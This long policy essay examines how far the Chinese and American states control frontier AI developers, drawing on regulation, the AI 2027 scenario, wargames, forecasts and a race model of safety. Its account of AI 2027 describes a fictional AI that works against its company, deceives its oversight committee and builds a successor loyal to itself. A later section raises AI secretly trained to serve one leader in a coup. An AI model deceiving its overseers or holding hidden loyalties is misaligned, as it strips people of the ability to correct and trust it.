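At the start of 2026, the Chinese government had much more power over its AI companies than the American government had over its own, and it used that power more routinely. Most leading Chinese developers are nevertheless private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI and MiniMax began as start-ups, and Alibaba is an online retailer with a large cloud business. The Cairo Review calls the arrangement "state steering". *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the terms "infrastructural statecraft" and "managed pluralism".

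### Permission to release a model

A company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public if the service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, a category that includes nearly any general chatbot. By October 31, 2026, companies had registered 1,245 services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had recorded another 955 applications that run on registered models. Judging by these totals, officials seem to let most ordinary products through, although the notice doesn't give the number of refusals.

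The rules behind the register date from 2023 and require services to uphold "core socialist values". They don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, so registration has the same gap as the American order of June 2026.

China's efforts to control releases abroad are newer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in the summer of 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offenses and restricting who may fund start-ups.

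The draft export controls that followed on October 16 were milder. They cover 23 AI technologies, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies had to register certain transfers from that day, while the public could comment until November 15. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the ministry's explanation for the state news agency Xinhua:

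- The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.
- A company would need a license to install a model containing restricted technology on a foreign customer's machines.
- Open-source releases would receive an automatic license, more or less on application.
- Foreigners could go on using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces without any license.

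The Chinese draft controls the movement of the technology itself and does not restrict foreigners' use of models that stay on the developer's servers. This is almost the reverse of the American restriction on Fable 5, which cut foreigners off from a model whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

DeepSeek and MiniMax went through the new procedure within a week. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that both had won approval for global use of their models (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, 2026). The account also said AI companies could keep commercializing "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). MiniMax itself told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed export registration for several recent models and some it had yet to release (Yicai,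 *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). Registration may be a formality for now, but through it officials learn about a model before launch, and they could easily stop granting the license automatically.

### Investigations, blocked deals and travel limits

Chinese regulators can also question a company without going to court. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly passing their customers' requests to Claude and harvesting the answers, a practice it calls illicit distillation. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot. By September 22, the agency had questioned staff at both companies but had not decided on a penalty.

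Anthropic attributed about 151 million of the roughly 190 million exchanges to Alibaba, which was not the focus of the investigation. That suggests the regulator cared more about what the companies had sent abroad than about how much they had copied. The Information's original report, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, describes the concern as sensitive user data reaching Claude.

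The state can also decide who may own a developer, even when the state doesn't own it. In April 2026, the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, even though Manus had already moved to Singapore.

Since early 2026, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg reported in September that officials had extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips, and planned to add more people over time (cited in InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, notes that the requirement is not a blanket ban. A regulation in force since September 15 also lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way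 that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

The travel limits, like the Defense Production Act, can't stop engineers from resigning, but an engineer who quits DeepSeek may still be unable to take a job in California. The limits could also keep Chinese safety researchers away from foreign colleagues, which would make any joint work on testing harder.

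### Chips, contracts, money and the party

Chinese officials have tried to influence which chips developers train on, with mixed results. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training its next model on Huawei's chips, so it went back to Nvidia's for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The pressure delayed the model, but DeepSeek still made the final choice. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new data centers with state funding had to use Chinese chips.

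The state is also a large customer. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's model to handle office work. The Cairo Review reports that China's latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and dispatching computing power. A developer that depended on that system would have to take seriously the priorities of the people running it, even without orders from them.

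State-backed investment tends to come from cities as well as the central government. In March 2025, investors owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) into Zhipu, the developer now known as Z.ai. Each city presumably wanted a successful AI company nearby, so the investors' interests may have differed from the central government's.

The Communist Party's influence is the hardest to document. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party organizations. In February 2025, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Xi Jinping addressed private entrepreneurs. His attendance shows that the top leadership had access to him, but it is poor evidence that anyone told him what to train.

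### The five decision rights at a Chinese developer

The table applies the five rights to companies like DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The last column is inference from the state's general powers.

| Decision right | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Start or stop training | Companies decide; officials pressed DeepSeek over its choice of chips | Officials could stop a run by withholding chips or power |
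| Hold the weights | Companies hold them, and anyone can download those they publish | Officials could obtain an unpublished model on request |
| Set permitted uses | The state sets content rules for public services | A company could not refuse a military or police use for long |
| Approve release | The state, through registration at home and, since October 2026, of certain transfers abroad | Officials could hold back a model without a public order |
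| Inspect | The regulator questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot | Officials could examine unreleased models and training records |

The inference about weights has some legal support. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 tells organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company would have little hope of resisting such a request in court. The October draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Officials evidently expect some models to be too closely tied to the state to export.

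The right to set permitted uses matters less in China because several developers publish the weights of their best models. A government office can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own machines, so it doesn't need to negotiate a usage policy the way the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Military use is therefore poor evidence that a company cooperated. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, but a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. The US government had an interest in making that claim, though Chinese developers are unlikely to publicize such work.

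This evidence suggests that the Chinese state controls the release of AI models more tightly than the American government does, but that companies in both countries still decide when to train them.

### Why Beijing might never seize a company

The Cairo Review argues against expecting Beijing to seize AI developers. Formal ownership would add little, because Beijing can already get most of what it wants through licensing, contracts, chips and instructions. It would also risk a lot, because the leading developers depend on young engineers, competition between companies and contact with researchers abroad. A nationalized developer that lost its best people or spent its time reporting to officials could fall behind even with the state's computing power. Chinese policy documents emphasize researchers' pay, their freedom to move between companies and institutes, and support for private firms,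 which suggests that officials take this risk seriously.

The first part is stronger. The travel limits complicate the second in two ways. They reduce the talent China would lose after a seizure, since a researcher who can't leave the country can't take a job at a foreign competitor. They also show that officials will accept some damage to morale in exchange for control. Bloomberg's report, as InternetUA relays it, suggests the limits may push ambitious people to choose early in their careers whether to stay or go. If so, some of the talent loss that is supposed to deter seizure has already begun without one. But a researcher forced to stay can still work without much enthusiasm, and that would hurt frontier research more than it would hurt coal mining.

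### What could push Beijing to centralize

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- An indispensable developer resists the state's guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis begins, for instance over Taiwan.
- American or allied developers cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
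- Developers move too much of their computing abroad or rely on foreign capital.

It considers the fourth perhaps the most important, and a US national project would make it much more likely. Even then, it expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and partnerships with state companies before any expropriation.

American export controls give China another reason to centralize, because they leave its developers with fewer advanced chips. Dividing a small supply among many competitors may leave none of them with enough for the largest training runs. Berg and Ho's estimate of the gain from pooling was for an American project, but a similar gain might strongly tempt a Chinese government that believed superintelligence was close.

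Mythos was an early test of the fourth condition, and Beijing did not respond by centralizing. The Straits Times reports that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, called for China to develop its own Mythos. Officials responded publicly with export controls. The October draft would even ease licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad, which suggests officials were not very alarmed about the fifth condition.

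Public evidence of a centralized AGI program is thin. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should use the "whole-nation system", the Chinese term for mobilizing resources behind a national goal. The agency that oversees the largest state companies has pressed them to invest more in computing, and the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has pursued AGI since 2020. These are signs of ambition and state funding, but none of them merges the leading developers or gives their chips to a single organization.

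Officials keep dealing with companies one at a time, which is evidence against such a program. They registered DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models for use abroad, summoned seven developers over data, and let cities back different firms. A government preparing to merge its developers would have less reason to help them win foreign customers separately. A secret program alongside the commercial ones remains possible, and it would be easier to hide in China than in the United States. The most likely signs of one would be well-known researchers who stop publishing, companies that stop releasing models, and large chip orders with no obvious user.

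### Each government as the other's evidence

According to the Cairo Review, the greatest danger is that each government will interpret the other's partial control as a military project. Chinese analysts point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override its security claims. They can also cite the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, the agency's former director on OpenAI's board, and the 2023 use of the Defense Production Act. When American executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, Chinese officials who already assume the companies and the government are intertwined may take this as national policy. American analysts often treat Chinese developers as already effectively nationalized.

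Both interpretations are partly true, which makes them hard to correct. But they leave out how often the companies and governments disagree. For example, Anthropic sued the Pentagon, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

Events in 2026 show how the feedback could work. After reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos against Chinese networks, Chinese officials became more worried about American AI and more protective of their own, and they tightened controls on exports and travel. Americans who already suspect a Chinese state project can now cite those controls as evidence of one when they argue for closer government control at home. The last step is more a risk than a documented result, and Beijing had other reasons for its controls, including Meta's attempt to buy Manus.

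The feedback has limits. Both governments want to sell AI abroad, and customers dislike suppliers that might cut them off. This may be one reason the October draft was much milder than the summer's discussions. In September, the two countries also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An earlier Cairo Review article expected such talks to be more useful for managing crises than for limiting arms. It suggests a narrow agenda that includes notifying each other before releasing models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

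A notice of that kind could help with one source of suspicion. The National Security Agency has a central role in the classified testing under the June order, and officials in Beijing have no good way to tell that testing from the first stage of a weapons program.

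## Scenarios, exercises, forecasts and polls

Suspicion between Washington and Beijing also drives the plot of *AI 2027*, the best-known month-by-month scenario of how the US government might gain control of a frontier developer. Scenarios like this can test whether a sequence of events is consistent. Games show how people react when they have to decide quickly, while forecasts and polls record what people expect or want. These sources are weaker evidence than what governments have done, but they cover situations that haven't happened yet.

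### How the government enters AI 2027

"AI 2027", a scenario published in 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors and is also racing a Chinese company called DeepCent. The government gains power over OpenBrain in small steps, mostly through a contract.

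| Date in the story | What the government does | Decision right it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon starts buying cyber and research work from OpenBrain | None |
| February 2027 | The president rejects nationalization for now; after China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team | A part in guarding the weights |
| May 2027 | The contract requires security clearances for staff who work on the models | None directly |
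| August 2027 | The White House plans how it could use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centers | None yet |
| October 2027 | An expanded contract creates a joint Oversight Committee | A share in decisions about training and internal use |
| November 2027, in one ending | The president uses the DPA against five trailing companies | Stopping their training |

Some employees who sympathize with AI safety are pushed out under the clearance rule because they are seen as potential whistleblowers. In October the *New York Times* publishes a leaked memo warning that OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The public backlash leads the White House to set up the Oversight Committee, on which company leaders and several government employees sit. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs down after employees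 protest.

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's leaders keep running the project and make quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and the successor feeds the committee evidence that it can be trusted. By 2028, people still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always accept the AI's recommendations.

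In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside researchers join the company, catch Agent-4 lying and get it shut down. The delay shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China, so the president uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The committee now has five to ten technology executives, some of them from the former competitors, and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules, and each member can read the others' conversations with the AI.

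Both endings begin with the same committee and the same contract, and only two votes separate them. The government's presence on the committee therefore doesn't decide the outcome. In the slowdown ending, heavier state control comes after the decision to be careful, as a way to protect the company's shrinking lead. The scenario recommends neither ending.

The legal steps are only partly sound. The August plan to take competitors' data centers would have to rely on the DPA's power to allocate resources, because the Act's requisition power has lapsed. The November version is more plausible because the competitors' leaders agree not to resist in return for a place in the project.

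The real government has been quicker to threaten force than the one in the story. In the story, officials first consider using the DPA in August 2027, to help the leading company. Hegseth threatened a leading company with it in February 2026. The story also has no dispute over what the military may do with a model, and has China begin nationalizing its AI research in mid-2026, which public evidence doesn't support. These errors are understandable in a single imagined path, but they are a reason to trust the scenario's politics less than its account of how AI speeds up AI research.

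### Revisions by its authors

Revisions to *AI 2027* have mostly concerned the scenario's speed. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the authors' most likely single year for AGI, and that their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the estimate to about 75%.

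The forecasts changed direction in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was speeding up its own development about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

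This matters for state control because the technology could advance as fast as it does in the scenario while the government acts more slowly. Real companies like OpenBrain might then reach that point under voluntary testing agreements, with no joint committee to vote on what they do.

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, gives governments a much larger role. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, so it is not evidence of what either government is likely to do.

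### What players do in games

Games are a partial check on a story like this, because the players don't have to follow the author's plot. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, usually has four teams representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours, and Ross Gruetzemacher, a Wichita State University professor who helped create it, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. Facilitators ran 43 games in about four years.

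Companies have their own teams in the game, so a government that wants control has to bargain with players who may refuse. This makes the game better suited to studying a takeover than an exercise in which everyone plays an official.

RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, uses the second design. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players act as the senior officials on the National Security Council. They face an acute AI crisis, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a response to the president. The design is fairly realistic about how such a decision would reach the president, but the organizers influence the result when they write the options, because players are much more likely to choose nationalization if it is listed.

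A second RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, is closer to the question of state control. China has started a huge AI program, and an American company asks Washington for support. RAND's *Infinite Potential* summary reports that players often favored capital investment and wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies. They also struggled to judge whether the technical claims behind the company's request were true, and stressed that the government needed to understand frontier AI better. This fits the view that officials will use funding and contracts, and seek more information about companies' AI work, before they seek ownership. But the company in the scenario wanted help, so we can learn little from it about how officials would treat a company that refused an order.

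Even a complete count of how often, and when, players chose state control in these games would be hard to interpret. If players took over a developer in 10 of 40 games, that would not imply a 25% chance in reality, because all 40 would share the same rules and no player would face a lawsuit, an election or a fall in the stock market. Comparing games with each other would be more useful. For instance, if players rarely took control until their country fell behind, that would support the idea that losing the lead is an important trigger.

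### A workshop that defined control

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports the most careful forecast, which comes from a three-hour online workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The organizers asked about the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, which they call AIR-10. Participants assumed that an American developer builds it by the end of 2035 and estimated the chance that a government-led project builds and acquires it.

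A project counts as government-led only if the government both decides when training starts and stops and gets the finished model to use as it sees fit. These conditions cover the first two of the five decision rights, along with the right to set permitted uses for the government's own copy. A law that only gave officials a copy of each powerful model would not qualify, nor would a power to halt training without a right to the model.

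The average estimate was 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. Participants also gave ranges for how far better information might move their answers, and these averaged 11% to 61%. The 34% breaks down as follows:

- a consortium of several laboratories that the government leads, 14%;
- a single private contractor, 9%;
- a government laboratory from start to finish, 4%;
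- a private project that the government nationalizes partway through, 4%;
- a company that the government legally compels to build the system, 3%.

The two routes that clearly involve a government laboratory total only 8%, although a consortium could also include one. Participants thought the government would prefer to draw on talent across the private sector and avoid favoring one company. They gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government did lead one.

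Historical data seemed to support a higher estimate. The organizers collected 35 American innovations in five categories, and the share with government-led projects ranged from 23% for past AI developments to 78% for very expensive projects. A simple model that treated the categories as equally informative gave 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data, but the group's final estimate stayed well below 59%.

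They were probably right to discount it. The data cover who first developed a technology, and the leading AI developers are already private. One participant pointed out that the government has led relatively few such projects since the Cold War. The data also leave out takeovers of existing industries, such as the Navy's control of radio in the First World War, so they may understate the chance of a takeover after a company has built the technology.

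The 34% covers only cases where the government leads the project that first reaches AIR-10, not later takeovers. *AI 2027* would probably count as a "no", because OpenBrain reaches a tenfold speedup in June 2027, four months before the Oversight Committee exists. Officials in the scenario later share control of the company and shut down its competitors. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after somebody had built it. The chance that the government eventually controls a very powerful system is therefore higher than the chance that it leads the first project to reach AIR-10.

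Faster progress widens that gap. Four participants thought a government project was less likely if AIR-10 arrived within a few years, because officials move slowly. Anyone who accepts the November update by Lifland and colleagues should probably give the workshop's question a probability below 34%, but still expect the government to step in later. However, the participants appear to have answered in 2025, before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the restriction of Fable 5, which both suggest the government is more willing to use force than many people expected.

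### Public forecasting sites

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, asks a broader question with a nearer deadline. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers AI projects as well as companies, and it showed a 20% chance that the government would take control of one before 2029.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has several narrower questions. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* counts ownership or control of a leading laboratory. *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027* requires direct management, operational control or the power to override the company's leaders on core business decisions, development or deployment. *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* covers "soft" and "hard" nationalization separately.

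| What has to happen | Source and date | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus, November 2025 | 82 | 20% |
| Government assumes ownership or control of a major AI laboratory before 2029 | Manifold, September 2025 | About 9 | 23% |
| Government takes functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | Manifold, April 2026 | About 4 | 14% |
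| "Soft" nationalization of xAI by January 1, 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | Not shown | 56% |
| "Hard" nationalization of xAI by January 1, 2030 | Manifold, September 2025 | Not shown | 30% |

For xAI, changing the definition from "hard" to "soft" nearly doubles the probability for the same deadline. The same Manifold question gave 64% and 39% for a frontier company not on its list.

The Manifold numbers are also hard to reconcile with one another. In September 2025, traders gave a 30% chance of hard nationalization for xAI by the start of 2030, but only a 23% chance that the government would own or control any major laboratory by the start of 2029. The extra year could explain some of the difference, but the question about any major laboratory is broader and ought to have a higher probability. With so few traders and no real money at stake, one person's bet can move the price a long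 way, so the Metaculus figure deserves much more weight.

Even careful wording leaves some cases unclear. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for 19 days. Under a literal reading of the Manifold question, that might count as overriding the company's leaders on deployment, although the question is plainly about something closer to a takeover. Conversely, a headline might call a government purchase of non-voting shares nationalization, even though the shares would give the government no vote on company decisions.

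The Metaculus figure predates the government's actions against Anthropic in 2026, so it may be a little low. About 20% is still a reasonable starting point for government control of an American developer before 2029. The government is considerably more likely to gain some narrower power, such as a binding veto over releases.

### Public opinion

Three workshop participants thought the political climate did not support nationalization and that the public and lobbyists would probably oppose it. They were guessing about public opinion, apparently before Sanders proposed his stock tax. The approval ratings in *AI 2027*, where 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain in July 2027, are fictional.

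A useful poll would have a separate question for each decision right. People may want officials to be able to stop a dangerous training run without wanting the government to own the company, or want a share of AI profits without wanting the president to choose how the military uses the models. A single question about "nationalization" would combine these views, and the answers would probably depend heavily on which party held the White House.

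## Would state control make development safer?

No government has yet run a frontier AI developer, so both sides argue mostly from theory about whether state control would make development safer. The usual case for a takeover is that competing companies cut corners to stay ahead, and a single project would not need to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this argument that helps show when it holds.

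### A model of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to another team with a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the winner. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

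Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds its nearest rival's by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D.

- By undercutting the leader, the rival can expect a payoff of almost s − D.
- By letting the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s.
- It therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

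The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, because a disaster would ruin it too. It therefore chooses s = min(1, D/e), the same result Armstrong and colleagues give. A longer lead makes the leader more careful, and a more hostile rival makes it less careful.

Merging the American developers could change both the lead and the enmity. Suppose the leader's nearest rival is another American company, 0.1 behind, with an enmity of only 0.25. Safety is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. After a merger, the nearest rival is a Chinese project 0.4 behind, with an enmity of 1. The lead and the enmity are both four times as large, so safety is still 0.4/1 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is still 60%.

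This example goes slightly beyond the original model, which gives every team the same enmity. When rivals differ, the leader has to deter all of them, so the lowest value of D/e sets its safety. If the Chinese project was 0.4 behind before the merger, it was already limiting safety to 0.4. Removing the American rival would then help only if the lead over the Chinese project also grew or the enmity between the two countries fell.

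| After the merger | Lead over the Chinese project | Effective enmity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pooled chips lengthen the lead | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| China merges its developers and catches up | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Whoever wins gives half the gains to causes both sides fully value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last row uses an extension from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), in which competitors promise to donate part of the winnings. This makes losing less bad, so competitors have less reason to take risks. The promise would be hard to enforce, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

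Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all possible leads. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, going from five teams to two lowers the average chance of disaster from about 92% to 83%. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers it by exactly the same amount. The percentages mean little, since the units are invented, but the comparison suggests that better relations between competitors could provide some of the safety benefit of a merger.

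The effect of a secretive state project on safety is unclear even in theory. In the 2013 model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a long lead deters rivals. Governments may not act like people in an experiment, but a merger that left China far behind might make its developers more reckless.

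The model leaves out most of what makes state control controversial. In it, teams choose their safety level once and cannot steal from, sabotage or regulate one another. Each team is a single decision-maker, so no official can overrule the safety staff. A working AI counts as a success no matter what its owners do with it.

### Security of the weights

A single project would give thieves fewer targets, and it could draw on the government's best security experts. Companies needed that help in 2024. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met even the third of RAND's five levels of protection for model weights. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a leading state.

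The number of companies matters because a thief needs to succeed at only one of them. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27%. Merging them into one project would reduce the risk of theft as long as that project's own risk stayed below 27%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons why state control might not make development safer. A single government project would be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. The government could instead supply strong security to several companies or require it of them. One objection is that a careless company would undo the others' work, but companies that could lose their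 license would have a strong reason to comply.

Forethought concludes that a merger would make the weights harder to steal but also make China more eager to steal them, so the overall effect is unclear. But most criminals and weaker states could not increase their efforts enough to keep up with the stronger security. Security is therefore a better argument for a merger when the goal is to keep dangerous models from terrorists than when it is to preserve a lead over China.

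### Time to pause

Pooling chips could speed up a merged project early on and give it a longer lead, which it could then use to slow down and work on safety at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would be worth about a year of growth in computing power, which suggests the gain could be large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also provides some theoretical support for merging. It cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them toward speed.

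The lead over China might be shorter than expected. Forethought gives three possible reasons: more bureaucracy, less innovation, and China merging its own AI projects in response. It adds that China might try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. I think politics is a bigger problem, because if Congress had funded the project to beat China, the project's leaders would find it hard to explain why they had stopped, even with a one-year lead.

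A merger would also end the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes, in which competitors examine one another's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers with safer products. It might not end racing entirely, because teams inside a single project could compete with one another. Forethought also thought the government could use regulation to prevent the worst of the racing among Western companies. That seemed more promising in 2024 than it does now, after a year in which Congress passed none of the leading bills. Without such a law, it is more plausible that only a merger would stop American companies from racing one another.

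### Concentration of power

A government that owned the only frontier project would have an advantage over everyone else in the country as well as abroad. Forethought gives three reasons. No competitor would have similar models or the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so the public would have weaker ones. The president could also pay much closer attention to one project than to five.

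In the extreme case, state control could make a coup easier. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs might not refuse. Somebody could also train the systems to be secretly loyal to a particular person, so that they appear to serve the public but would side with that person in a crisis. Outside experts are the most likely to catch this, and a merger would leave fewer of them.

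The main reply is that private companies offer no guarantee against tyranny either. The public doesn't elect their chief executives, and a company that pulled far enough ahead would have no real competitors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a fast intelligence explosion after which the first project to build AGI, whoever ran it, could decide whether to give power back to others. Having several projects protects the public only if they stay fairly close in capability. One way to keep them close would be to require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

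A state project could have safeguards too. Congress could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies, and let many firms adapt its models and sell access to them. But officials could later drop these rules, whereas competition doesn't depend on their permission. Judge Lin found retaliation in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which is a reason to take the danger seriously, although her ruling also shows that courts can still restrain the government.

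Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that centralizing Western development would be bad on balance because of this concentration of power. This guess depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but add three percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then be worthwhile if the original chance of a takeover were above 12%. Someone who thinks that chance is 40% could accept all of Forethought's worries about coups and still favor a merger if they thought it would reduce the risk that much, which Forethought doubts.

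### Democratic ownership and the free-market reply

The journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks power is more concentrated now, in the hands of a few billionaires, than it would be under state control. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership a "sovereignty question", and wants the government to take the companies without paying their owners. Part of his case is about safety. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and asks why anyone who believes this would go on building it. He also objects to a bill Anthropic has drafted, which he says would have regulators block a model only if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

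*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in the Forever Wars newsletter, describes how a takeover might happen. When the AI boom ends and the companies ask for a rescue, the government could use the Defense Production Act to set contract prices so low that they would be close to confiscation, or put the companies into receivership. The essay acknowledges that the act may not allow outright nationalization. It suggests that Congress restore the act's lapsed requisition title, and even that a future government threaten to add justices to the Supreme Court so that it abandons the steel seizure precedent. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) make a milder proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, where they argue that a public owner could align the models to democratic values instead of profits.

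The weakness in these arguments is their assumption that state ownership would bring democratic control. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) makes this objection from the left, arguing that the people whose lives AI changes most should have a real say in how companies develop it, and that nationalization alone would deepen the harm under the current administration. Ackerman admits that he has no full program for what the state would do with the companies. Without one, a takeover would let whoever was president make the training and release decisions.

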